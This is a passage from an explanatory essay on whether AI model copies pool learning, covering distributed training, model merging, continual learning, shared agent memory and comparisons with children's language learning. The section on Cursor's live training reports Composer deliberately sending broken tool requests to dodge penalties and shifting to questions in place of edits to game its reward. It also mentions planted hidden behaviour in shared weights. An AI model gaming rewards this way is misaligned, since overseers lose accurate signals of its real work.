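Experiments confirm that much of the data exchanged between copies is unnecessary. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, cut the updates to 4 bits per weight with no loss of performance. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated training across four sites connected by long-distance fibre. A tiny network with 22,000 weights, trained until it stopped improving, needed about 5 bits per weight. A language model with 70 million weights did just as well with about one bit per weight, or with random noise as strong as the update.

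That second result comes from single runs that covered only the early part of training, when precise updates probably matter least. The one-bit version failed on the fully trained tiny network, so Reddy concludes only that between one and five bits are needed. But each block of 32 weights shares a number that sets the overall size of its changes, and errors in one in a million of the bits encoding these numbers ruined the run.

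### Copies that learn apart

Copies in data-parallel training average their gradients at every step, so they stay identical. Hinton's students, who take separate courses, seem more like copies that train separately for a while before combining their updates. DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication"), a method Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, trains copies this way.

Each copy starts from shared weights w and takes a number of steps on its own data, often 30 to several hundred. Copy i ends up with weights wᵢ. The system then averages the changes that the n copies have made and applies the result to the shared weights. In its simplest form, the rule is

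new w = w + η × [(w₁ − w) + (w₂ − w) + … + (wₙ − w)] / n

where η again sets the size of the step. In practice, DiLoCo adds momentum, which means that each shared step continues partly in the direction of earlier ones. All the copies then restart from the new shared weights. DiLoCo was designed for computers in different places with slow connections between them, and the copies need to communicate only once per round.

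Charles and colleagues trained models with 35 million to 10 billion weights this way, using one to eight copies that synchronised every 30 steps. In *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) used smaller models but up to 128 copies. They also tested their own version, IsoLoCo, which stops a few strong directions from dominating the averaged change. The table gives the final loss by number of copies. Within each row, the model size and the total amount of text are the same, and the text is divided among the copies.

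| Study, method and number of weights | Data-parallel | 1 copy | 2 | 4 | 8 | 32 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charles and colleagues, DiLoCo, 35 million | 3.485 | 3.482 | 3.508 | 3.554 | 3.621 | | |
| Charles and colleagues, DiLoCo, 2.4 billion | 2.326 | 2.317 | 2.323 | 2.332 | 2.351 | | |
| Charles and colleagues, DiLoCo, 10 billion | 2.090 | 2.086 | 2.086 | 2.096 | | | |
| Horoi and colleagues, DiLoCo, 178 million | 2.881 | 2.869 | 2.882 | 2.911 | 2.950 | 3.077 | 3.355 |
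| Horoi and colleagues, IsoLoCo, 178 million | 2.881 | 2.842 | 2.852 | 2.864 | 2.889 | 2.992 | 3.160 |
| Horoi and colleagues, DiLoCo, 512 million | 2.633 | 2.630 | 2.639 | 2.653 | 2.675 | 2.767 | |

No row shows a lower loss with more copies than with one. With 178 million weights, going from one DiLoCo copy to 128 lowered the probability the model typically gave the correct next token by almost 40%. With 2.4 billion weights, going from one copy to eight lowered it by about 3%. DiLoCo sometimes beats data-parallel training even with only one copy, which has no others to learn from, so the improvement must come from the momentum in the shared step.

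These results are strong evidence that pooling itself adds no ability when the text stays the same. They don't measure how much worse a copy would be if it were trained on only an eighth of the text without pooling, which is closer to the comparison Hinton has in mind.

Using more copies hurts performance because the copies drift apart, and changes that suit one can partly cancel or disrupt another's. IsoLoCo got most of its benefit from weakening the few directions that dominated the average of the copies' changes. It considerably reduced the damage with 128 copies, but the best result of all still came from IsoLoCo with a single copy.

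Averaging the copies less often also raises the loss. Horoi and colleagues found that DiLoCo's loss with eight copies rose from 2.950 when the copies synchronised every 30 steps to 3.008 when they synchronised every 240 steps.

It isn't clear whether larger models tolerate separation better. Charles and colleagues found that they did, at intervals of up to 300 steps. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports the opposite at intervals of 1,000 steps. These made little difference to a model with 160 million weights but noticeably hurt models with 600 million and 1.5 billion. Size may not be the reason, though, because the smallest model learned from different text than the 600-million one.

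Despite these costs, eight copies that communicate rarely can match ordinary training fairly well. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* let the copies run without waiting for one another. The resulting models, with up to nine billion weights, did about as well on tests as models from data-parallel training.

The main gain from training independent copies was reliability. If a training system has 1.2 million chips and each fails once a year on average, some chip fails about every 26 seconds. In simulations of such a system, data-parallel training spent 58% of its time on useful work, even though it could carry on with the remaining hardware. Training eight independent copies raised this to 88%, and the resulting model averaged 69.8 on language tests, compared with 69.7 for data-parallel training. When the researchers repeated the experiment with four times the hardware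 for half of the computation, training with independent copies finished in 62% of the original time, close to the best possible, again with no real change in scores.

The savings in communication also suggest that the number of bits exchanged, which Hinton uses in his comparison, is a poor measure of what copies learn from one another. In Charles and colleagues' experiments on models with 4 and 10 billion weights, DiLoCo reduced total traffic by a factor of more than 100, and with two copies it produced slightly better models than data-parallel training did. If the number of bits were a good measure, removing 99% of them should have made the models much worse.

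### Merging models that trained separately

Hinton's students would differ even more if each finished a whole course before sharing anything. The closest equivalent is model merging, in which developers train copies of one pretrained model on different tasks, then combine them into a single model. A common method, task arithmetic, subtracts the original weights from each trained copy's weights, adds up the differences, multiplies the total by a chosen number and adds the result to the original weights. Horoi and colleagues point out that the simplest form of DiLoCo repeats this procedure many times, with much shorter periods of separate training.

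As Horoi and colleagues summarise earlier research, a model merged from several specialists can do better across all their tasks than any one of them, but it often does worse than each specialist at that specialist's own task. The problem grows with the number of models and the length of their separate training, because their changes to the weights conflict. If a thousand copies trained separately and averaged their weights only at the end, they would therefore probably lose much of what they had learned. The copies Hinton describes share what they learn throughout training, which avoids most of the problem.

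Merging also depends on a common starting point. Copies that start from the same pretrained weights usually stay similar enough for an average of them to work, but models that start from different random weights usually don't, even if they have learned the same things. For example, two tiny networks might each have one unit that detects feathers and one that detects fur, but in opposite positions. Both can tell a bird from a cat, but averaging their weights position by position makes both units respond to a mixture of feathers and fur, so the merged network can no longer tell the animals apart.

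Hinton gives a similar reason why a teacher's connection strengths would be useless in a pupil's brain. The advantage he describes is therefore limited to copies of the same model. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, could not make a better model by averaging the weights of their current ones.

Models from different developers can still learn from one another's outputs by distillation, but what they pick up can depend on whether they started from the same weights. In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls, had it generate sequences of numbers, and trained a second model on the filtered sequences. If the second model had started from the same weights, it then named owls as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%, even though the sequences contained no mention of animals. The preference mostly did not transfer when the two models had different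 starting weights.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a result that helps explain this. If teacher and student share their starting weights and the teacher has changed only slightly, a small training step on the teacher's outputs can't move the student away from the teacher, whatever those outputs are about. Copies of a model can therefore pass on more through text than a human reader could find in it. The evidence so far is about traits such as preferences. It doesn't show that a model could learn chemistry from another model's random numbers. The student would need text about chemistry for that, and such text can teach a model with any starting weights.

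## Whether models in use learn from one another

Copies of a model ordinarily stop sharing updates once the developer releases it. If one instance then works out that a company's database records some prices in cents and others in dollars, every other instance remains as likely to misread those prices as before, even those helping other employees of the same company.

Researchers use the term continual learning for lasting improvement from experience after a model has gone into use. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of AI agents on sequences of professional assignments, describes it with a formula:

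(θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e)

Here θ stands for the weights, s for whatever the system stores outside them, such as notes, and e for new experience. The procedure U updates θ and s to θ′ and s′. In most current products, U does not change the weights, so the system has to store anything it retains from experience in s.

An instance can also learn within a session, because each answer depends on the conversation so far. This learning is lost when the conversation ends unless the software saves some of it. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that Claude seems to remember its users because the software keeps information from chats in a separate database. The model can consult this database like a file attachment, but its weights don't change.

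### Why developers freeze the weights

Researchers showed in 1989 that training a network on new material can overwrite what it already knows. Transformer's article warns that enough updates, even from well-meaning users, would probably make a model forget its original training.

Testing is another reason to keep a model's weights fixed while people use it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes the usual cycle, in which people use a frozen model for months while the developer collects feedback, then trains, tests and releases a successor. If the weights changed whenever a user accepted or rejected a suggestion, the model in month six would no longer be the one the developer had tested.

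Giving each user a separate version would also be expensive, because a chip works efficiently when it applies one set of weights to many requests at once. Dwarkesh Patel estimates in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that a model like DeepSeek V3 needs more than 2,400 requests at a time to make full use of the hardware. One person with a private set of weights might need over 100 times as much computing for the same work. Updating one shared set of weights avoids this expense, but then anything bad the model learns from one user can affect everyone. Patel raises the possibility that users could plant hidden malicious behaviour in the shared model.

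### Cursor's live training

The best-documented exception comes from Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on people's everyday use of it. The method is reinforcement learning, which means training by trial and reward, and each cycle has five steps:

1. The editor records how users respond to the current version, over billions of tokens of interaction.
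2. Cursor's software converts these responses into rewards.
3. The training system calculates how to adjust all the weights and applies the changes.
4. The new version takes a set of tests, including Cursor's own benchmark, to check that it hasn't become significantly worse at anything.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases it to users, and the cycle can begin again.

The cycle takes about five hours, so something that annoys programmers in Lisbon in the morning could change how Composer behaves in Toronto that evening. Cursor pools the experience and trains one model on it, so it doesn't need to merge separately trained copies.

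Speed also makes the training work better, because users' reactions are most informative about the version they used. If Cursor trained on reactions to an older version, it would be more likely to push a change past the point where it helped.

Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, which compare results from groups of users given different versions. The share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Few other studies of learning in use show gains in real work, but these gains are small, and the largest is in speed.

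Cursor is reporting on its own product and gives neither raw rates nor margins of error. The result probably isn't due to chance, though. If half of all edits normally survive, a test would need roughly 31,000 edits in each group to reliably detect a relative rise of 2.28%, and a popular editor can collect that many quickly. The more serious limitations are that Cursor chose which measures to publish and that none of them shows whether Composer can now solve problems it couldn't solve before.

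Jackson and colleagues add that the rewards are noisy and that the model improves only with large batches. A rough calculation helps explain why. Suppose a cycle uses two billion tokens, a session runs to 20,000 tokens, and each session yields one yes-or-no verdict. The 100,000 verdicts contain at most 100,000 bits. A pretraining batch of 36 million tokens, less than a fiftieth as much text, contains about 94 million bits of new information by the estimate given earlier. Cursor's real rewards are more detailed than one verdict per session, but a user's reaction still conveys very little of what happened in the session.

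Composer twice learned a bad habit from its rewards. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a malformed command to read a file. A broken request therefore let the model avoid a penalty, and Composer began making them deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken requests as failures. Later, Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made. Its rate of editing would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

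Both cases show the drawback of sharing every lesson with every instance. A bad habit that enters Composer's weights reaches all of its users at the next release, whereas a programmer who discovers a way to look busy harms only one team. Jackson and colleagues see a compensating advantage in learning from real users, who complain when a model games its rewards, while a simulated test records a higher score.

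Live training also accounts for only part of what Composer can do, because users' reactions refined a model that could already program. Both Composer 2 and its successor started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes further pretraining to add coding knowledge, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning. Cursor's *Composer 2.5* attributes the successor's improvement to more training, harder simulated tasks and new learning methods.

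### Sessions that train the next version

Other developers can pass on experience, though more slowly, by training the next model on records of how people used the last one. Terms that Anthropic introduced in August 2025 let people with personal accounts choose whether the company may train on their chats and coding sessions. If they agree, it can keep the data for up to five years. OpenAI's policy in 2025 was to train on personal ChatGPT conversations unless the user opted out. Both companies excluded business customers' data by default, which leaves out much of the experience that would be most useful for learning a job.

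A raw transcript of a user's session mixes anything worth learning with mistakes, dead ends and private details. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose a method that first extracts reusable knowledge from users' sessions, then trains the model until that knowledge is in its weights. A lesson from one session can then reach instances that are never given the extracted notes.

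Such training would favour lessons that many users teach. The experiments on training data showed that models learn a fact better when it appears in many documents, and a correction that one accountant makes once appears in only one conversation. A fault that thousands of people complain about is much more likely to affect the next version. The next release may well be more polite, or better at a popular programming language, and still contain no information about that accountant's ledgers.

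Learning from one another during use can explain only a little of frontier models' present lead over the average person. A new model already achieves its test scores on the day of release, before the public has used it. Training on records of earlier models' use may have contributed to those scores, but developers don't publish how much. Models also outscored crowd workers on exams in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT existed.

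As of December 2026, no leading laboratory seems to have released a general-purpose model that updates its weights from users' sessions between releases. Their products do keep notes, and *Continual Learning Exam* describes memories and reusable skills in OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Cowork. It froze the weights of all 11 models it tested. Some companies also let customers do their own model training. Dotson (2026), in *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models*, reported that Microsoft's November updates to its Foundry platform let experts rate an agent's work and let organisations apply reinforcement learning to supported models using their own data. An organisation can improve its own agents this way, but that does not by itself improve instances elsewhere.

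### Notes that instances share

Instances of one model have the same weights, so a note written by one should be as useful to another as to the one that wrote it, if they face similar tasks. Tests of whether an agent benefits from its own saved experience therefore also indicate how much instances could gain from sharing theirs.

In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave five AI agents sequences of related machine-learning problems, usually with 30 minutes for each. One version of each agent kept its conversation, files and results from earlier problems, and the other started afresh every time. A quarter of the way through the allotted time, the experienced versions led by an average of 24 points on a 100-point scale. By the deadline the average lead was 1.2 points, and the experienced version was still ahead for only two of the five agents. Experience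 mostly saved time, much as extra copies do in pretraining. With longer or harder problems, the fresh versions might not have caught up.

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, chose problems with hidden regularities that a model couldn't know from pretraining. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The tables have obscure names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for some other goods. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. The score for learning is

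gain = (reward with experience − reward without) / (maximum reward − reward without)

A system that scored 0.40 from a fresh start and 0.55 with experience, out of a maximum of 1, would have a gain of 25%. The best system in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 given its entire history, achieved 25.4%. Agents often persisted in early mistakes even after feedback showed their answers were wrong.

The models gained less when they condensed the history into notes. With a notepad, Sonnet's gain fell to 18.2%, and that of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fell from 20.1% to 7.8%. A more elaborate system that maintained a playbook of lessons achieved 8.6% and cost the most to run. Agents evidently lose something useful when they choose what to write down. Keeping the full history works for 40 questions, but no model could read the full history of a million instances before each task.

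These models date from early 2026, and newer ones may use notes better. In October the best system on *Continual Learning Exam*, Claude Opus 5 running in Anthropic's Claude Code software, passed 47.7% of 600 levels. Each of the exam's 120 tasks has five levels that build on one another, and the system completed 23.3% of the tasks. These results are harder to interpret than a gain score, since an agent may fail a level because it forgot a lesson or because the work was too difficult, and it can't attempt the later levels after failing. Feedback and a second try raised the typical system's pass rate by 5.3 percentage points.

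*Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI* (2026) tested sharing directly. Ten agents answered 50 questions each and pooled their successful attempts and the rules they drew from them. Their success rate reached 62%, the same rate a single agent reached after answering all 500 questions alone. The ten agents thus learned as much from 500 attempts as the single agent did, in a tenth of the rounds. However, the ten sets seem to have been the same 50 questions in different orders. If so, agents could look up another agent's solution to the question they were answering, which is easier than applying a general lesson.

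Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled test in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*. They simulated 20 users, each with a separate agent that had to navigate real websites using recorded pages. The demonstrations for each website belonged to one user, and the tasks on that website went to another. With no memory, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 took the right step 36.9% of the time. This rose to 43.1% with its own user's experience of other sites, and to 47.2% when it could also use other users' experience. Across four models, sharing improved accuracy by 2.35 to 4.10 percentage points over an agent's own memory alone.

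The researchers then redistributed the same tasks and demonstrations among the users:

| Tasks for which the user already had experience of that website | Gain from sharing (points) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4.10 |
| 49.6% | 1.30 |
| 98.8% | −0.13 |

Sharing helped when it gave the agent something it lacked, and made no real difference when the agent already had it. We would expect this if instances gain only from new information that others contribute.

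The quality of that information matters too. When Hu and colleagues replaced the human demonstrations in the main test with recordings of agents' own attempts, accuracy fell by 5.90 points with sharing and by 1.53 without it, enough to eliminate sharing's 4.10-point lead. In a separate test on delivery, shopping and travel tasks, agents shared experience only from attempts that had fully succeeded, and average success rose by 1.25 to 2.46 points. Instances may therefore need a way to identify their successful attempts before sharing helps much.

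Some memories should stay private. Hu and colleagues found that average success was lower when agents could also read other users' preferences. The agents sometimes followed the wrong person's preferences, even though labels showed whose preferences they were and the instructions told the agents not to. Agents did best when they shared procedures, such as how to book a trip, and looked up the traveller's preferences separately. *MemCo* (2026) similarly notes that a lesson from one environment may not suit another.

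### Teams of instances

Instances can also help one another during a task without any of them learning anything lasting. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) gave pairs of GPT-6 Astra agents a job that required each to obtain a value from the other. Both agents succeeded in 49 of 50 trials when they shared a place to store notes, and in none of 50 when each had a private store. A second implementation of the experiment gave 47 and 0. These results show that the agents could use a shared store, but the job was impossible without one, so they don't measure how much sharing helps with work that a single instance could do alone.

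Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) gives a more practical example. A system in which Claude Opus 4 directed several instances of the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone on the company's internal test of research tasks. But such systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and token use explained 80% of the variation in performance on a public test of web research. Much of the system's advantage may have come from using more tokens.

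*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) compared 180 arrangements of agents under matched budgets. A team with a coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which several agents can divide among themselves. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. Agents in a team use part of their budget to message each other, which leaves less for the problem itself, so a team does better only if there is work to divide.

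Second opinions are worth less when everyone makes the same mistakes. Suppose n instances each estimate a number, their errors have variance σ², and the correlation between any two errors is ρ. The error of their average then has variance

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

If the estimates from different instances have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging ten of them reduces the variance to 55% of a single instance's. Averaging a million reduces it to about 50%, the same as averaging two independent estimates.

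Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random wrong answers on four-option questions would have matched a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

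Instances of a single model should be even more alike. A vote among them, like low-temperature sampling, removes errors that vary between attempts but keeps those that come from the weights. A reviewer with the same weights may also miss these errors. Epoch found that models preferred their own output to better human work, which suggests that this happens in practice. Teams of models from different companies would help somewhat, but less than their separate origins suggest.

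### What pooled experience might add up to

If instances could learn on the job as people do and combine what they learned, they would have a much larger advantage than today's models get from notes. Patel described this possibility to Ilya Sutskever, who by then ran Safe Superintelligence, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. Patel imagined instances of one model working throughout the economy, each learning a different job. If the developer combined what they learned, the model could do every job. Patel thought this would amount to superintelligence even if the model never improved its own software, because people can't merge their minds.

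Sutskever had already described a system like a brilliant and eager 15-year-old, who knows little but can go out and learn to be a programmer or a doctor, rather than a finished machine that knows every job on the day of release. But he didn't directly endorse Patel's conclusion. He answered that very rapid economic growth was possible but its speed was hard to predict. He said an efficient worker pushes towards fast growth, but the world is large, its parts move at different speeds, and some countries will have stricter rules than others.

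Patel argues in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that written notes can't produce such a model. He imagines a line of students who have never played the saxophone. The first takes one lesson and writes notes for the next, who reads them, tries to play and adds more. Patel says no set of notes would let a newcomer play well at the first attempt, however many students had added to it, because that skill has to build up in one brain. He thinks the same is true of much of what people learn at work.

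Patel's saxophone analogy fits some lessons better than others. A note that electronics prices are in cents gives the next instance everything it needs, but knowing when a client's polite email means trouble is harder to pass on in writing, as playing the saxophone is. Asawa and colleagues found that even on fairly factual tasks, models learned more from a full record of their experience than from notes about it, which gives Patel some support.

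A developer can also go beyond notes by training a later version on the records of a million instances. Cursor already does something similar for one kind of work. A model could also learn things from these records that no document contains, because they can include what happened afterwards. A model trained on the outcomes of ten million diagnoses would have had feedback on far more cases than any doctor sees in a career, so pooling records could in principle make it better than the best doctors.

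For models in use to learn from one another, someone has to know the outcome of their work and be allowed to share it. Cursor usually has a user's reaction within an hour. A doctor may wait months to find out whether a treatment worked, and a manager may never find out whether another candidate would have been better. Each instance would also have to learn well from limited experience, which current models may do much less efficiently than people.

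Patel concedes that combining separately updated versions into one model may be harder than updating a single customer's version, but he expects developers to solve the problem. *Are we in a continual learning overhang?* also suggests that methods for continual learning in the weights may be closer than many people assume. Developers could avoid the losses from merging by training one model on all customers' records, but only if customers share them.

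Patel expects laboratories to push for permission to train on customers' sessions, by subsidising those who agree and perhaps withholding the best models from those who refuse. A laboratory with more users would then have more experience to learn from and could extend its lead. He also expects customers to resist becoming dependent on one supplier, and AI systems to become more varied as they learn from different experience. If a bank trains a private version of a model on its own work, that version may become excellent at the work without any instance outside the bank gaining what it learned.

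## How much models and people learn from the same amount of experience

Ferenc Huszár, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Cambridge, objected in 2023 that parallel copies help only if each copy learns enough from each experience. His example was a new word-order rule, which a person can apply after one sentence. Someone asked to put every verb last, for instance, can immediately say "The dog the postman bit." A network that learns only by gradient steps, each of which barely changes its weights, would need a great many such sentences.

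Some arithmetic shows how much is enough. Suppose n copies and one person all have the same number of experiences, and no two copies learn the same thing. If a copy learns a fraction e of what the person learns from each experience, the copies together learn more than the person only when

n × e > 1

A thousand copies can therefore be very inefficient learners and still learn more in total than one person, as long as each learns more than a thousandth as much from an experience as the person would. If each learns only a ten-thousandth as much, the thousand copies together learn a tenth as much as the person. In practice, copies learn many of the same things, so each has to learn somewhat more than a thousandth as much.

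### Learning within a session

Huszár's example no longer distinguishes people from models, because a current model can follow such a rule once a user states it, without any change to its weights. *Are we in a continual learning overhang?* argues that models can also learn a new notation or writing style from a few examples, often about as efficiently as people do. The unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 are stronger evidence, because the number of moves measures how much experience each player needed. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful player on almost every level.

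Models have had more trouble when the new material is long and the task has many conditions. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading models from late 2025 on 1,899 tasks that depend on unfamiliar material, such as the laws of an invented country or the manual for a new product. Without the material, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. With it, the models solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%.

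One task came with the documentation for a fictional fleet of delivery drones. The user wanted an urgent delivery of hazardous goods in gusting wind, using a command that would skip the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro recognised that the command didn't exist and refused to use it. But its alternative left out the compulsory airspace request and didn't specify the drone or the destination, so it met only two of the four requirements.

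The scoring is strict because an answer must meet every requirement of a task, and tasks have 16.6 requirements on average. A model that met each requirement 92% of the time, independently of the others, would solve only about a quarter of the tasks. Scores also varied with the kind of learning. GPT-5.1 solved more than 40% of the tasks that involved applying written regulations. The ten models averaged 11.8% on tasks that required finding a pattern in data or working inside a simulated environment.

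*CL-bench* gives scores only for models, so it can't show whether people would do better. Those models are now about a year old, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose fast in 2026, so the *CL-bench* figures are a poor guide to what current models can learn in a session.

### Learning that lasts

Huszár's objection still applies to learning that has to last beyond the session. *Are we in a continual learning overhang?* compares today's models to patients with a form of amnesia who remember their past and can follow a conversation but can't form new memories.

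Developers can put new knowledge into the weights by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples, but what the model learns is often narrow. Lukas Berglund and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model fine-tuned on sentences of the form "A is B" often couldn't answer the reverse question. For example, a model trained on the fact that an invented person directed an invented film could answer questions about what the person had done, but not about who directed the film.

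*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) compared how models learn from a prompt and from fine-tuning, using invented information that pretraining couldn't have supplied. In some cases, the models drew more of the right conclusions from the prompt. Fine-tuning worked better once the researchers added to the training data conclusions that a model had drawn from the information in a prompt. The models could evidently make these inferences, but fine-tuning on the facts alone didn't produce them.

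Learning several facts in a row is harder still. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught twenty facts, one after another, to models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The models could recite a new fact more easily than they could use it to answer an unfamiliar question. Varied examples helped more than repeating the same one, and whether the models retained a fact depended on how the researchers taught the later ones. A new employee who heard twenty facts once each in a morning would probably forget some too, but could use the ones they remembered without hearing them in a dozen different wordings.

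Even within a session, a model can lose what it learned earlier when it learns something new. *Are we in a continual learning overhang?* describes a Google experiment in which a model learned to translate Manchu and Kalamang, two languages with very little written text, one after the other. An ordinary model lost much of the first language when it learned the second. A modified version, in which different groups of weights updated at different speeds, kept nearly all of it. The largest model in these experiments had eight billion weights, far fewer than a frontier model.

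There are few precise comparisons with people. Asawa and colleagues have a benchmark that measures how much systems gain from experience, but they are still preparing human scores for some of its tasks.

### A child's words and a model's words

Quantities of experience are easiest to compare for language. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) starts from the estimate that children acquire language from 100 million words or less, roughly what a child has met by the early teens. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) gives an estimate of about 50 million words by age five. At that rate a 13-year-old would have heard 130 million, so the two estimates agree fairly well.

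Meta pretrained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and Alibaba reported about 36 trillion for Qwen3 in 2025. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so these come to roughly 11 trillion and 27 trillion words. A child who heard ten million words a year would hear 100 million in ten years. Llama processed about 110,000 times that many, and Qwen3 about 270,000 times. The child would need more than a million years to hear as many words as Llama processed.

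This ratio compares only how much language Llama and a 13-year-old take in, though people often treat it as a measure of how inefficient models are. Llama also knows far more chemistry and law than any 13-year-old. To measure efficiency, researchers have to give a model as little text as a child gets and see what it learns.

### Models raised on a child's share of text

In the BabyLM competition, which began in 2023, entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. One of the main tests, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Bazin and colleagues collected the best results.

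| Learner | Words in training data | Score on BLiMP |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | | 50% |
| GPT-2 design | 100 million | 75% |
| GPT-BERT | 10 million | 81% |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million | 86% |
| Individual adults | | about 90% |
| Adults' combined answers | | 96% |

GPT-BERT, which won the BabyLM Challenge in 2024, learns both to predict the next token and to fill in missing ones. It did much better than the older GPT-2 design when trained on the same number of words, so language models are inefficient partly because of how they learn. Training on ten times as much text raised the score by only five points.

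*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some of these small models come close to a Llama model with 70 billion weights on BLiMP. Trillions of extra words therefore add little to a model's grasp of basic grammar but much more to its knowledge. On a test of everyday facts, the small models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, and on a set of reading and reasoning tasks they scored below both people and Llama. This supports Hinton's first cause, because the small models mainly lack what a wide range of text would teach.

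The result for grammar needs some qualification. Models in the 2025 competition could go through their text ten times, for a total of a billion words, whereas a child hears each sentence once. The organisers of an earlier round defended repetition by arguing that people can revisit their memories, but Bazin and colleagues object that the organisers gave no evidence for this. Small models also do badly on the rarer constructions that linguists find most interesting. A GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 65% on a test of these constructions and barely beat chance at forming questions. Children master adult-like grammar by about age five, with half as many words as the largest BabyLM models get.

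Wilcox (2025) is more hopeful, concluding from the first competition that a human-scale amount of text can teach a model robust generalisations about language, though not yet in the way a child learns them. Both readings fit the scores. A model can learn most grammar from as many words as a child encounters, but it seems to use those words differently than a child does. Models trained on 4.3 million words did equally well whether the words came from conversations with children or from Wikipedia, and putting easy sentences before hard ones has not consistently improved results.

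In 2025, no entry in the 100-million-word category beat the previous year's winner, GPT-BERT, on the language tasks. The best new model averaged 58.4, while the strongest version of GPT-BERT averaged 63.0.

Charpentier and colleagues also found that these small models couldn't reliably learn from examples in a prompt. This ability relies on parts of the network that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and continue it in the same way. In earlier research that the paper cites, those parts developed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, about 20 to 40 times as many words as a child has met by the early teens. The fast learning within a session that answers Huszár's example therefore depends on first learning slowly from a great deal of text.

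### What the word count leaves out

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in 2024 that children get far more data than models once vision is included. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimated that the optic nerves carry about 20 megabytes a second. This comes to roughly a million billion bytes, about 50 times as much as the text used to train the largest models of the time. The child would still have almost 40 times as much data as a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, at two bytes each.

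Most of the bytes LeCun counts are redundant, as are most of Hinton's trillions of bits. A child who looks at a wall for a minute receives more than a gigabyte and learns almost nothing. People who are blind from birth learn language, mathematics and law without any visual data, although they have touch and hearing. Vision probably explains much of why people can catch a ball or load a dishwasher after so little practice, but much less of why they can learn a rule from so few sentences.

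The BabyLM competition offers a little evidence on whether visual input helps models learn language. The best models in its category for learning from both pictures and words averaged 55.8 on the language tasks, well below the best text-only models. The organisers suspect that the design of the category holds these models back, and captioned photographs are a poor substitute for a child's four years of visual experience.

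Evolution may also give people a head start. A network begins with random weights, whereas a baby's brain has a structure that natural selection has shaped over hundreds of millions of years. If so, a fair comparison would count evolution as part of human training. Ilya Sutskever finds such a head start plausible for vision, hearing and movement. In his 2025 interview with Patel, he recalled LeCun's observation that teenagers learn to drive in about ten hours, and added that at five he could already recognise cars well enough for driving.

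He doubts that evolution explains how people learn mathematics and programming, which are too recent for it to have shaped. If people also learn these quickly and reliably, he argues, they may have a better method of learning. In his view, current models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compares them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. A more gifted student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well and later has the better career. He says a 15-year-old knows much less than a model but knows it more deeply.

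The size of the genome supports part of his argument. Human DNA has about three billion base pairs, each worth at most two bits, so it can hold about 750 megabytes. A model with a trillion weights can store over 300 times as much, at an estimated two bits per weight. Evolution therefore can't have given people anything close to a model's knowledge, though 750 megabytes is plenty for encoding a good way of learning. Sutskever's reply is evidence against inborn skill at algebra, but the better method of learning he has in mind would be a product of evolution too.

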